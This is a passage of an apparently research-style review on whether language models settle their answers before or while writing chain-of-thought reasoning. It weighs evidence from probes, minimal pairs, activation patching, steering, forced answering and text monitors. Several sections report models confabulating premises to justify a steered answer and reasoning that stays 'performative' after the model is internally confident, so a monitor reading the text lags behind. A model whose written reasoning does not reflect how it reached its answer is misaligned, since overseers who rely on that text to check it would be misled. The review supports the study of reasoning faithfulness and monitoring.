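In December 2024, Kudo and colleagues posted a first version with a different conclusion. They held that models solved one-step subproblems, such as B=2+3, before the chain began and did longer calculations during it. In that case, the model would compute B before the chain and A during it. In the published version, the models "have not derived an answer" when they read the problem, and instead compute both values while writing.

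A likely explanation for the difference is the rule that keeps the test sums out of the training problems. Only 110 sums and differences of two single digits have a single-digit result. Without the rule, 10,000 training problems would contain each of them about 90 times, and a probe could learn which result goes with which pair of digits. It would then appear to read B from any hidden state that held the digits and the sign in a suitable form, even if the model hadn't computed B. If the probes behind the first conclusion were trained on the test sums, this could account for most of what they found. The choice of threshold can't explain the difference, because the published results are much the same for thresholds from 85 to 95 percent, and the 50.5 percent accuracy for B is far below all of them.

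The revision is a useful warning because both conclusions concern the same kind of problem and instrument. A detail of how the researchers split their data could be enough to change whether B appears to form before or after the chain's first token.

### A digit that ordinary probes miss

The published conclusion still depends on the assumption that B is absent if a probe fails to find it. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) tests that assumption on a digit that the model only has to carry along from the question, which is much simpler than computing a sum.

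Merin, an independent researcher, took school-level word problems and made ten copies of each, identical except for the last digit of one number. Prompts that differ in a single token like this are called minimal pairs. The hidden states at the last token of the prompt can differ within such a family only because of that digit. Merin subtracted the family's average from each of them:

trace of the digit = hidden state for one copy − average over the ten copies

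A probe trained on these traces predicted the digit in unseen questions with an average accuracy of 79 to 88 percent in three models and an accuracy of 92 to 97 percent in a fourth, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The models therefore encode the digit at the end of the prompt. An ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time, was 12 to 27 percent accurate when trained on the same small set of questions. With 45,000 training questions, its best accuracy was 52 percent, in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and it did not exceed 29 percent in any other layer of that model.

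The ordinary probe fails because the digit changes the hidden state only slightly, while different questions change it a great deal in the same directions. Subtracting the family average removes the differences between questions. (This also means the minimal-pair probe can't decode a new prompt by itself, since it needs the other versions for comparison.)

It is less clear how far this applies to Kudo and colleagues. Their problems differ only in digits, letters and signs, and ordinary probes do much better on such prompts. In bare additions such as "What is 247 plus 580?", Merin's ordinary probe read both numbers almost perfectly. But when Merin repeated the Level 3 experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, an ordinary probe at the last prompt token read the second digit of B's equation with 99.8 percent accuracy and the first with only 59 percent. Minimal pairs read that first digit with 100 percent accuracy.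 Under the 90 percent rule, a researcher looking at that token would have concluded that the model no longer had one of the two numbers it was supposed to add.

A probe's success is also ambiguous. Merin added an irrelevant sentence to the word problems, such as "a nearby park has 43 red benches", and varied either the number or the colour. In one model, the colour could be decoded at the end of the prompt with at least 99 percent accuracy using minimal pairs. If even the colour of a bench can be decoded there, the digits 2 and 3 surely can be too, and a probe that appears to find their sum, 5, may be computing it from them. So t* can be too late, because the probe misses a value that is there, or too early, because the probe computes the value from the inputs.

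### Copied, mixed or computed

Merin's protocol tries to separate the possibilities one at a time. Even if the hidden state holds only separate copies of the 2 and the 3, a linear probe can predict their sum better than chance, because two large digits make a large sum more likely. Merin therefore trains the same probe on a plain list of the digits and calls the resulting accuracy the copy ceiling. Only accuracy above that ceiling shows that the model has combined the digits in some way.

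On the Level 3 problems, Qwen2.5-7B passed this test before the chain of thought began. Merin examined two tokens, the last digit of B's equation and the last token of the prompt. At these tokens, accuracy for B, scored by its remainder after division by five, was 12 to 38 percentage points above the ceiling.

Combining digits is still not the same as adding them. A hidden state might contain a distinctive pattern for "2 with 3" that supports many results equally, including 5, 6 and 1. To rule this out, Merin compares problems that differ only in the sign of B's equation. After removing the copies, Merin calculates how much of the remaining variation in the hidden states the sum explains, and how much the difference explains:

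D₊ = sum's share − difference's share, on problems with a plus

D₋ = difference's share − sum's share, on problems with a minus

I = ½ × (D₊ + D₋)

If a model calculates B, the sum should explain more of its hidden states than the difference does on plus problems, and the difference should explain more on minus problems, so both D₊ and D₋ should be positive. If the difference explains more whatever the sign, this bias adds to D₋, subtracts the same amount from D₊ and cancels out of I. Passing the test also requires I to be at least 30 percent of the average share that the required result explains. Merin chose that threshold using 420 simulated sets of hidden states that contained copies and mixtures but no calculated result. The highest ratio among them was 19 percent.

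An earlier version of this test compared probe accuracies instead of shares of variation, and it failed its control. One token before the model wrote B, when B must be available, probes could read the sum and the difference almost equally well. They could also read four random functions of the two digits with 99 to 100 percent accuracy. Computing random functions would not help the model, so the probes must have memorised the answers from a code for the pair of digits. The same kind of memorising could have produced misleading results in the first version of Kudo and colleagues' study.

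The revised test gave no clear result before the chain. The value of I was slightly positive at both tokens (0.020 and 0.010), but the hidden states favoured the difference even on plus problems. This does not show that B is absent. In Merin's control experiments, the test worked one token before the model wrote a value but gave the same unclear pattern three tokens before, so it may lose its power a short distance from the written number.

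Merin also studied Ouro-1.4B, a "looped" model that runs the same layers up to four times, on word problems such as 30 + 30 − 13. While the model was writing the answer, 47, its hidden states contained a weak signal for the unwritten 60, and that signal followed the sign of the first operation. But 60 is also 47 + 13, so the model might have passed through 60 on the way to 47, or it might have reached 47 some other way and kept a copy of the 13. Both would produce the same readings, so no probe could distinguish them.

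### Testing whether the value is used

The third part of the protocol is an intervention, which Merin calls a clamp. The experimenter replaces only the part of the hidden state that seems to represent B with its value from another problem. The experimenter first removes any overlap between this part and the directions that represent the copied digits, because otherwise the clamp could change the answer by changing a digit. For comparison, the experimenter also clamps a random set of directions.

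A control with facts instead of numbers shows why this step is needed. Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B to complete sentences of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", which the model does without writing the country's name. Clamping the country to a different one at the city's name changed the answer to that country's capital in 79 percent of cases, so the model was using an unwritten intermediate value there. At the last token of the prompt, a simple readout found the country with 92 to 100 percent accuracy from layer 12 onwards, but clamping it changed nothing. Replacing the entire hidden state at that token in the middle layers also changed nothing. A probe alone would therefore have found the country at a token where the model was not using it.

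On the arithmetic problems, Merin applied the clamp to the short chain, "B=5, A=6". Replacing the whole hidden state at the end of B's equation made the model write the other problem's value for B in 96 percent of pairs, and replacing only the copied digit did so equally often. Replacing only B's own directions, with the copies removed, did so in 2 percent. With the copies left in, the figure would have been 30 percent, and the model would have appeared to have B's value ready before the chain.

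### Answering without a chain

The clamp depends on finding the right directions, so Merin also ran a blunter test that doesn't require them, using problems that the model answers directly, without writing B. Five tokens, mostly punctuation and letters, separate B's equation from the token just before the answer. If the model calculates B when it reads the equation and passes it along, the value should travel through those five tokens. Merin replaced the entire hidden state at all five, after every layer, with states from another problem.

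In one set of problem pairs, both problems had the same answer but different values of B. For example, "A=1+B, B=3+2" and "A=2+B, B=2+2" both have the answer 6, but B is 5 in the first and 4 in the second. If a patch from the second problem into the first carries over a B of 4, the model should add it to the 1 in the first problem and answer 5, which is the answer to neither problem. In a second set, the paired problems added the same number to B but had different answers, so a patch carrying either B or a finished answer would produce the other problem's answer.

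| What Merin replaced | First digit of B's equation differs | Second digit differs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal answers: all five tokens | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Equal answers: the digit that differs | 90% | 88% |
| Different answers: all five tokens | 8.1% | 8.3% |
| Different answers: the digit that differs | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Different answers: only the "=" before the answer | 5.8% | 5.4% |

The percentages show how often the model gave the answer that the patch predicted, in 1,000 pairs of each type. The first row is strong evidence that the model does not carry B by itself past its equation. It goes back to the digits in the problem in fairly late layers. Replacing those digits stopped having much effect after layer 23 of 28, so the model had already taken the information it used from them by then.

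The 8 percent in the third row is harder to interpret. It is clearly above zero but below the 10 percent Merin required in advance. Most of it comes from the "=" just before the answer, which belongs to the line the model is completing. If that line counts as output, the result fits the view that models don't derive answers while reading the problem. If it counts as part of the prompt, the model may have had a weak early version of the answer, or of B together with the other number.

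With that reservation, the experiment supports Kudo and colleagues' conclusion better than their probe does. On these direct-answer problems, the probe read B with up to 58 percent accuracy at the last token of the prompt. The model doesn't carry B through that token, so the probe's partial success there doesn't indicate a partial calculation that the answer would use.

The evidence covers only one of the nine models and one of the five levels, and only single-digit problems that the model answered correctly. Larger models may work differently. Claude Opus 4.5 went through two intermediate values in order at the end of its prompt, and among Kudo and colleagues' models, the one with the highest reading for B before the chain had 32 billion parameters.

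### What remains undecided when there is a chain

The patching result applies to direct answers, but the original question was about chains. For chains, Merin's protocol can't determine whether the model has B before it starts writing. The digits are combined, the sign test is unclear at a distance where it may not work, and the clamp finds at most a very small effect. These results are consistent with a model that had computed B faintly, or had stored it in a format or position that the tests don't cover.

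We can be more certain that the chain makes little use of an early B, if there is one. In the long format, Merin replaced the whole hidden state from layer 12 onwards, either at the end of B's equation or at the last prompt token, and the B that the model wrote did not change in any of the 40 pairs. This check was informal, but it fits Kudo and colleagues' finding that the model takes B from the equation it has just restated. In the short format, which has no restated equation, nearly all the influence came from the copied digit.

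If the model computed B early but didn't use that value, these chains would be about as faithful in practice. A probe might show a long lead, but the text would still report the calculation that led to the answer. The short format leaves more room for doubt, because the model writes nothing between the problem and "B=5". Merin's five-token replacement could be tried there, on the tokens between B's equation and the written 5. If the model still wrote its own value for B, it would have to be going back to the digits when it writes "B=", and the original study's lead of about one token would be about right.

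## Reading the answer before the reasoning begins

On Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic problems, probes found almost no trace of the final answer at the end of the prompt. On simple yes-or-no questions, a probe in the same place can often predict the model's answer almost perfectly. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, found this in five models with between 1.5 and 9 billion parameters. (Their study has also circulated as *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*.) Developers had trained these models to follow instructions, but not to reason at length. The questions were of four kinds:

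- Anachronisms: does a sentence about the past contain something from the wrong period, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima?
- Social judgement: is an action, such as telling on people, acceptable?
- Sports: is a sentence that links an athlete to a move or event plausible?
- Logical deduction: given the order of three objects, is a further statement about them right?

### A probe at the last token of the prompt

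Each prompt contained four worked examples with written reasoning and ended with "Let's think step by step:". Cox and colleagues recorded the hidden state at that final colon, the last token before the model starts writing. They did this for 500 training questions per task, sorted the hidden states by the answer the model went on to give, and averaged each group. The probe is the difference between the averages:

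w = average hidden state before a "yes" − average hidden state before a "no"

For a new question with hidden state x, the score is the cosine of the angle between x and w:

score = (x · w) / (|x| × |w|)

A high score predicts "yes". A probe this simple is unlikely to compute the answer itself. The options (A) and (B) also came in random order, so detecting a letter would not have helped the probe.

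The table gives AUCs for 500 new questions per task. An AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen question the model answered "yes" scores higher than a randomly chosen question it answered "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Model | Anachronisms | Social judgement | Sports | Logical deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
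| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 |

These figures come from the layer that scored highest on the test questions themselves, which slightly inflates the weaker results. The strong results are still impressive because the probe predicts the model's own answers, including its mistakes. Gemma 2 2B got only 77 percent of the anachronism questions right, so a probe that detected only the correct answer would have scored far below 0.997.

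Cox and colleagues argue that scores are lower for logical deduction because the models probably work out those answers as they write. Writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most on that task, by up to 24 percentage points. This explanation fits the differences between tasks but not the differences between models. Gemma 2 9B, which gained the 24 points on logical deduction, also had the most predictable answers on that task, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the least predictable ones. A weak model's answers may be partly random, in which case no probe could predict them well.

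### Steering towards the other answer

To test whether the direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added it to the hidden states while the model wrote:

new state at token t = old state at token t + α × w, for every token t after the prompt

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative α towards "no". The researchers took questions the model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the wrong answer, raising the strength in steps of 2, up to 20, as long as the output stayed readable. For comparison, they pushed equally hard in random directions at right angles to w.

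Steering along w changed more than half of the answers. This is weak evidence by itself, because a model guessing between two options would also change about half of its correct answers. The share of answers changed by random directions leveled off near 50 percent at high strengths. But w changed more answers than the random directions for every model and task, which is better evidence. The gap was widest in the two largest models, which the random directions affected least.

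GPT-5-mini then checked the chains that ended in a wrong answer for false premises and for conclusions that did not follow. Cox and colleagues highlight two patterns. In what they call confabulation, the model invents a premise that supports the new answer. Asked about telling on people, Qwen 2.5 1.5B equated it with whistleblowing and called it commendable. In non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow. Gemma 2 2B wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that they were the cheapest.

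More chains had both invented premises and a faulty conclusion than had either fault alone. Among 200 of the chains, GPT-5-mini found both faults in 108, only invented premises in 47, only a faulty conclusion in 40, and neither in 5. When Cox and colleagues had it classify these chains a second time to check its consistency, it gave the same label 81.5 percent of the time. Chains with both faults became more common as the steering got stronger, so some of the changed answers probably came from a general breakdown in reasoning.

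### Was the answer settled in advance?

Cox and colleagues reply to two objections. The first is that steering merely damages the model's reasoning. They note that steering in random directions has a weaker effect, and argue that a damaged model could not produce false premises that fit the new answer so well. The second is that steering changes the content of the chain, which then changes the answer as it normally would. They point to cases of non-entailment, where the chain still supports the old answer but the model gives the new one.

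An earlier version of the study, which covered only Gemma 2 9B, considered whether steering might corrupt the model's beliefs and the model might then reason faithfully from those false beliefs. The researchers thought this unlikely, because random false beliefs would rarely make an implausible sentence plausible. For example, a sentence about a basketball player taking a penalty kick would seem plausible only if the model connected that particular player with football.

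These replies support the claim that w carries meaning relevant to the answer. They don't show that the model had settled on an answer before the chain, because the steering began after the prompt and continued through the final answer. It didn't change the hidden state at the colon, where the probe had read the answer. Steering towards "implausible" while the model writes its final answer would produce the non-entailment that Cox and colleagues observed. Steering towards "plausible" while the model writes its premises could also make it favour premises that fit that answer, even if it had no answer in advance.

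Cox and colleagues accept much of this in the revised paper. They say the direction is available before the chain of thought begins and affects the answer, but they don't take a position on whether steering changes an earlier commitment. They suggest testing this by stopping the steering before the model states its answer. A more direct test would change only the hidden state at the colon, with no intervention at later tokens.

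Another of their experiments tests more directly whether the answers were settled. For each model and task, they took 50 correct responses and replaced the chain of thought, once with just three dots and once with a version that GPT-5 had edited as lightly as possible to imply the opposite answer without stating it.

| Task | Accuracy gained from the chain, in points | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by a wrong chain |
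|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | −10 to 12 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social judgement | −1 to 3 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 7 to 11 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0 to 24 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On anachronisms, the wrong chain changed more than half of every model's answers, although the probe had predicted those answers almost perfectly. By the standard used earlier, most of these inclinations were not decisions. On social judgement, most answers survived, so the case that the model settled its answer in advance is much stronger there. Cox and colleagues describe the early answers as "held defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can overturn them. That description is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than saying the model has already decided.

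The early inclination may still shape the chain in normal use. A model inclined to call a sentence anachronistic may write premises that support this, and then draw its answer from those premises. The chain would then influence the answer even though the probe could predict both. Substituting a chain can't show how often this happens, because the early inclination has no effect on what the substituted chain says.

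The probe and the dot replacement also gave conflicting results about which answers were ready before the reasoning began. The probe predicted Gemma 2 9B's sports answers well (AUC 0.956), but replacing the chain with dots changed 52 percent of them. Something in the hidden state predicted answers that the model would often not have given at once. Qwen 2.5 3B's logical deduction answers were hard to predict (AUC 0.690), yet the dots changed none of the 50. The model may have worked out those answers while it read the cue after the dots, or the probe may have missed them. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* therefore recommends checking early probe readings against the answer the model prefers at that point, and checking whether that preference lasts.

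### Should I walk to the car wash?

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, July 2026) reported an early answer that was usually wrong. The question was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is "drive", because the car must be there, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recommended walking. Jo reproduced the mistake in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, with five sets of instructions and with its reasoning mode on and off. Across these conditions, 85 to 100 percent of the first recommendations in sampled responses were to walk. Only the short distance in the prompt suggested this answer, whereas Mirtaheri and Belkin's experiments used planted hints.

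Reasoning at length hardly helped. It seemed to help in the first run, but Jo had limited responses to 1,024 tokens, and many stopped before giving an answer. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the apparent benefit almost disappeared. Only 10 of the 210 responses recommended driving, nine of them with reasoning on.

Jo looked for the answer inside the model with an activation oracle, a language model that other researchers had trained to answer questions about hidden states. The results depended on how the question was worded. Given hidden states from the recommendation itself, the oracle answered "walk" in 2 of 16 cases when asked what answer the model would give, and in 11 of 16 when asked to choose between walking and driving. With the second wording and hidden states from just before the recommendation, it answered "walk" for 15 of 22 responses (68 percent), compared with 17 percent for hidden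 states from unrelated prompts.

This is weak evidence that the model's answer was already fixed. The oracle output "walk" for 10 of the 16 responses that recommended walking, and for 5 of the 6 that recommended driving. Jo suggests that walking is the model's default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides it late. But these readings were taken immediately before the recommendation, when the default should already have been overridden in the responses that recommended driving. The oracle may just be detecting that the question is about a short trip. At the start of the response, it output "walk" in only 6 of the 16 walking cases, so the evidence that the answer exists before any reasoning is even weaker. Jo calls these results preliminary, and they don't test Cox and colleagues' probe.

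### Forecasts made without reasoning

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studies models trained to forecast events, such as where a court hearing will take place. The prompt usually includes news articles, and the model reasons before it gives an answer and the probability that the answer is right. The researchers made a 32-billion-parameter forecaster answer without reasoning by giving it an empty reasoning section followed by the cue for an answer. They compared these answers with the most common of ten answers it gave after reasoning.

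The two matched on 67 percent of the 302 test questions, and on 64 and 56 percent in two further sets. As with the 70 percent in the earlier example, we can't tell from these averages whether the model had settled on an answer or was only leaning toward it. The averages also need a baseline, because a forecaster's reasoned answers vary from run to run. In a smaller model from the same family, even with little randomness in sampling, only 66 percent of the reasoned answers to a question agreed with the most common one. The forced answer may therefore match the usual reasoned answer about as often as another reasoned answer would.

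The model's stated confidence changed even less. Its average confidence on each question with reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its average confidence without reasoning. But a model can be equally unsure of two different forecasts, so similar confidence doesn't show that the answer stayed the same. Sarfati and colleagues note that stated confidence mostly tracks how hard a question is, and is little help in predicting whether reasoning would change the answer.

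Their measure of how far the model was undecided is more useful. They found the eight most probable forced answers, rescaled the probabilities p to add up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

H = −Σ p × ln p

H is 0 when one answer has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads over more answers. They then divided the questions into thirds.

| Spread of the forced answers | Accuracy when forced | Accuracy after reasoning |
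|---|---|---|
| Low | 54% | 56% |
| Middle | 35% | 39% |
| High | 9% | 13% |

Reasoning added little in any group. When the top forced answer was wrong, the chain led to the right answer in 4 percent of cases and to the same wrong answer in 72 percent. In the remaining quarter or so, the model apparently switched to a different wrong answer. Sarfati and colleagues also trained a classifier on the spread and similar signals to choose which questions the model should answer immediately. This cut token use by 30 to 47 percent with no measurable loss of accuracy, which is good evidence that many of the chains were unnecessary.

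### Predicting success is different from predicting the answer

Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes on the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter forecaster, but trained them to predict whether its forecast would be correct. At the end of the prompt, the probes reached an AUC of about 0.76. A probe could do this by detecting that a question is hard, or that an article mentions the answer, even if the model had no answer yet.

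Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, had made a similar prediction for mathematics problems. They recorded hidden states from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B before the first token of the chain of thought, and trained a small neural network to predict whether the chain would end in the right answer. The network was right 60 to 76 percent of the time on three sets of problems, where guessing would give 50 percent. But BERT, an older language model given only the text of the prompt, was right 54 to 69 percent of the time. For any one model and set of problems, using the hidden states instead of the text improved accuracy by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. Most of this accuracy could therefore be achieved from the wording of the problem alone.

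Afzal and colleagues suggested that the early hidden states might contain the answer as well, but their own test gives this little support. They stopped Llama halfway through its chain on 100 problems from each set and told it to give the answer if it already had it. The reply matched the eventual answer in 28 to 42 percent of cases. Even with 99 percent of the chain written, the match was only 57 percent on the hardest set, so the interruption itself must have disrupted the model. The halfway figures therefore probably understate how often Llama could have given its eventual answer at that point.

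### A decision that appears only at the end

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) provides the clearest contrary case. In it, Qwen3-8B reads part of a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is the right choice in about 13 percent of cases, for instance when the group has accepted a false fact. Mendi and Bent trained linear probes to predict the model's decision and compared them with a classifier that used only the words of the conversation.

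| Where they probed | AUC |
|---|---|
| Words of the conversation only | 0.631 |
| Before the chain | 0.664 |
| 25, 50 and 75 percent of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
| End of the chain | 0.976 |

Before the chain begins, the probes' small advantage over the text-only classifier is within the margin of error. Three quarters of the way through, they still do no better than the classifier. The jump in their performance at the end is weaker evidence about timing, because by then the probes may be detecting a decision already written in the chain. Because no measurements were taken between 75 percent and the end, the probes' lead could be anywhere from one token to a quarter of the chain.

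Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned the same model to give its decision immediately, with no chain. A probe at the end of the prompt then reached 0.997. This model has to write its decision as the next token, so the decision precedes the output by only the ordinary minimum. This control shows that a linear probe can find a decision at that position when there is one. The low reading before the reasoning model's chain is therefore unlikely to be caused by the method, although that model could store an early decision in a different form.

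A five-way probe identified what kind of contribution the group needed, such as a correction or a definition, with 51 percent accuracy before the chain of thought began and 34 percent at its end. Probes trained on shuffled labels reached 29 percent. The model seems to encode the situation when it reads the conversation and select a response later.

The experiments used conversations shortened to three lines. On complete conversations, the probe did modestly better than the text-only classifier before the chain began, but still much worse than it did at the end. Mendi and Bent therefore limit their conclusion to the shortened format.

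They also tested whether the content of the chain mattered. Cutting the second half changed 28 percent of decisions, and replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40 percent. The first result alone is weak evidence that the model needed the missing text, because Qwen3-8B tends to speak at almost every opportunity without usable reasoning, so disturbing the chain in any way pushes it towards speaking. The evidence that content matters is the difference of about 12 points, since keeping the first half of the real chain preserved more of the original decisions than filler did.

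### What makes an answer readable early

Early answers are most readable in tasks that need recognition more than calculation. For example, mentioning an iPhone is enough to make a sentence about Iwo Jima anachronistic. When Cox and colleagues passed their anachronism probes through the model's output layer, the top-ranked words included "impossible", so the probes probably detect a general concept that happens to determine the answer. In logical deduction, the model has to combine two statements about order before any such concept applies. Kudo and colleagues' sums depend even less on recognition, because no single feature of the problem gives the result.

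The number of possible answers also matters. A probe for a yes-or-no answer only has to distinguish two cases, so a vague signal of implausibility is enough, but that signal would not help a probe identify a specific number such as 107.

It also matters whether the chain has anything to add. Sarfati and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter forecaster was right 86 to 94 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned the correct answer, and about 30 percent of the time otherwise. Reasoning can't supply a missing news report, so the forecast made at the start is often as good as the one at the end. In Why2Speak, by contrast, the unmodified model without a chain chose to speak at 99 percent of the moments when it should have stayed silent, so there was no useful decision to read in advance.

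The accuracy a model gains from a chain is only a rough guide to whether its answer can be read before the reasoning begins. On anachronisms, Qwen 2.5 7B was right 75 percent of the time without a chain and 87 percent with one, yet the probe, reading the hidden states at the colon before the chain, perfectly predicted the answers the model gave after it. The information that separated right answers from wrong ones seems to have been present at the colon, but the model did not use it when told to answer directly. However, the examples in the direct prompt contained no reasoning, so the hidden states may also have differed.

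Training can change the outcome even when the task stays the same, as it did for Mendi and Bent's fine-tuned model. Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments on GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering. The probe scored much lower than in the other models on every task except anachronisms, where it still exceeded 0.9. Steering had almost no effect beyond that of random directions, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suspect that such models rely more on what they write in the chain and less on an early answer. But the random directions also changed few answers, so GPT-OSS-20B may just be harder to steer by this method.

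## Following the answer through long reasoning traces

Cox and colleagues took one reading, just before the chain began. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens after that point, and an early leaning toward an answer may strengthen, fade or reverse. Several groups have therefore tracked the answer through whole traces and compared it, at each point, with what the text had revealed by then.

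### Three predictions from the same trace

*Reasoning Theater*, by Siddharth Boppana, Annabel Ma and colleagues, does this for two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. The models answered multiple-choice questions with four options. Some came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad set of exam questions that mostly need recall. Others came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions that mostly need several steps of reasoning. At each point in a trace, the researchers predicted the model's final choice in three ways:

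- An attention probe read the hidden states of every token so far, at one layer. It gave each token a learned weight, combined them and output a probability for each option.
- Forced answering ended the reasoning, supplied the opening of an answer and recorded the model's probability for each letter.
- A text monitor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace so far and named the option the model seemed to be heading for. Its instructions were to reply "N/A" rather than guess early.

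On the MMLU questions, the probe and the forced answers were usually right from the start of the trace, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began with low accuracy and improved together. Boppana and colleagues express this contrast as a difference in slopes. They fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy, find its slope in each twentieth of the trace and average the differences:

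slope gap = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

The gap is 0.5 if the probe stays at 90 percent while the monitor climbs from 40 to 90 percent over the trace, and 0 if both climb at the same rate.

| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
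| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

By this measure, DeepSeek-R1's text revealed its answers to the harder questions about as fast as the answers became available. The difference between the two benchmarks was much smaller for GPT-OSS, whose gap on GPQA-Diamond was still about half its gap on MMLU.

The slope gap measures how fast the text catches up with the probe, so it has to be read together with the size of the initial difference between the probe and the monitor. The slope gap would also be 0 if the probe stayed at 90 percent and the monitor at 40 percent until the end, even though such a trace would conceal the answer throughout. The initial difference was also much smaller on GPQA-Diamond.

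The size of the difference depends partly on how cautious the monitor is, since a monitor more willing to guess would name the answer earlier. On an easy question, any competent model could also predict DeepSeek-R1's choice from the question alone, because DeepSeek-R1 is usually right. The MMLU result therefore shows that the text had not yet revealed the answer, but not that DeepSeek-R1 would have kept that answer if its reasoning had supported a different one.

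Averages over traces of different lengths can also be hard to interpret. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) found that after only a few tokens of reasoning, simple probes could predict whether a model would succeed. Predictive accuracy dropped on harder questions. David attributes this to selection, since hard questions make up a disproportionate share of long traces. Boppana and colleagues avoid part of this problem by measuring position as a percentage of each trace, but the halfway point may then be a few paragraphs into one trace and dozens into another.

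The researchers also used the probes to end reasoning early, stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95 percent confident and taking the probe's prediction as the answer. This saved 68 percent of the tokens on MMLU while keeping 97 percent of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond it saved 33 percent with no loss of accuracy, so about a third of the text was unnecessary for the result even on questions where the text kept pace with the answer. The researchers call text "performative" when it continues after the model is internally confident but does not reveal that confidence. Their summary of *Reasoning Theater* adds that the word does not imply deception.

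### What a probe that sees the whole question may add

An ordinary linear probe, which reads one token at a time, averaged 32 percent accuracy on DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, barely above the chance rate of about 28 percent. The attention probe reached 88 percent. Boppana and colleagues infer that the model doesn't keep its answer in a readable form at every token, so a probe has to find the tokens that hold it.

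Those tokens can include the question and its four options. The attention probe predicted the final answer better than chance while the model was still reading the question. The hidden state at each option may contain a faint signal of how well that option fits, and the probe could learn to compare the four signals and output the letter of the option with the strongest one. The model might make the same comparison, but the probe's success doesn't show that the model has already done so.

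As a control, the researchers trained the same kind of probe on random labels, and it scored 28 percent. They take this as evidence that the real probe reads an existing answer instead of computing one, but the control is too weak to show that. Random labels contain no rule that could carry over to new questions, so a probe trained on them would fail on a test set no matter how much computation it could do.

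Forced answering gives better evidence. Early in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, when the probe and the forced answer disagreed, the forced answer more often matched the model's final choice. DeepSeek-R1 could therefore produce most of these answers itself with only a short cue. For GPT-OSS on MMLU, the probe matched the final choice more often. A useful further check would be to let the probe combine only the hidden states of the written reasoning, excluding those of the question.

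### Larger models have more answers ready

Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU experiment on four smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's reasoning. The table gives the best probe's accuracy, averaged over all positions in the trace.

| Model size | Average probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 55% |
| 7 billion | 64% |
| 14 billion | 72% |
| 32 billion | 73% |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek-R1) | 88% |

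In the smallest model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace, whereas in DeepSeek-R1 it was accurate almost immediately. The difference between the probe and the monitor was also smaller in the smaller models, particularly in the first half, which suggests that these models did more of the computation while writing the trace.

The trend is plausible, since a larger model can recall more facts without reasoning, but it is less regular than the averages suggest. The three middle models had very similar curves. For the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the probes failed at many layers, which the researchers suspect was a training problem. DeepSeek-R1 also differs from the others in architecture and training, so size may not explain its lead over them. The probes were well ahead of forced answers in the smaller models too. They may have been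 combining information that the models hadn't combined, or the interruption may have disrupted the models, as Boppana and colleagues suspect.

If the trend continues, the leading closed models should have even more answers ready before they write, at least on questions as easy as these. Outside researchers can't test this with probes because they can't access the hidden states. The developers can, and Anthropic has published readings of Claude's hidden states, but its arithmetic examples cover sums Claude did silently, not long written traces.

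### Do "wait" and "aha" mark a change of mind?

Long traces often contain phrases such as "Wait" or "I see now", which read like changes of mind. These phrases are misleading if the model's internal answer never changed. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash label what they call inflections, which are paragraphs that correct an earlier step, report a new insight or question previous reasoning.

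They then separated out the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or more throughout. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, this was 215 of 522 traces. Inflections occurred about once every 50 paragraphs in these confident traces and once every 22 in the rest (0.020 and 0.045 per step). GPT-OSS had more inflections but a similar ratio, with 0.053 per step in confident traces and 0.096 in the rest.

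These rates show that inflections are about twice as common when the probe detects some uncertainty, so "wait" is a weak sign of real doubt. Many inflections still occur in traces where the probe detects none. The rates therefore don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that inflections appear "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the model's internal belief.

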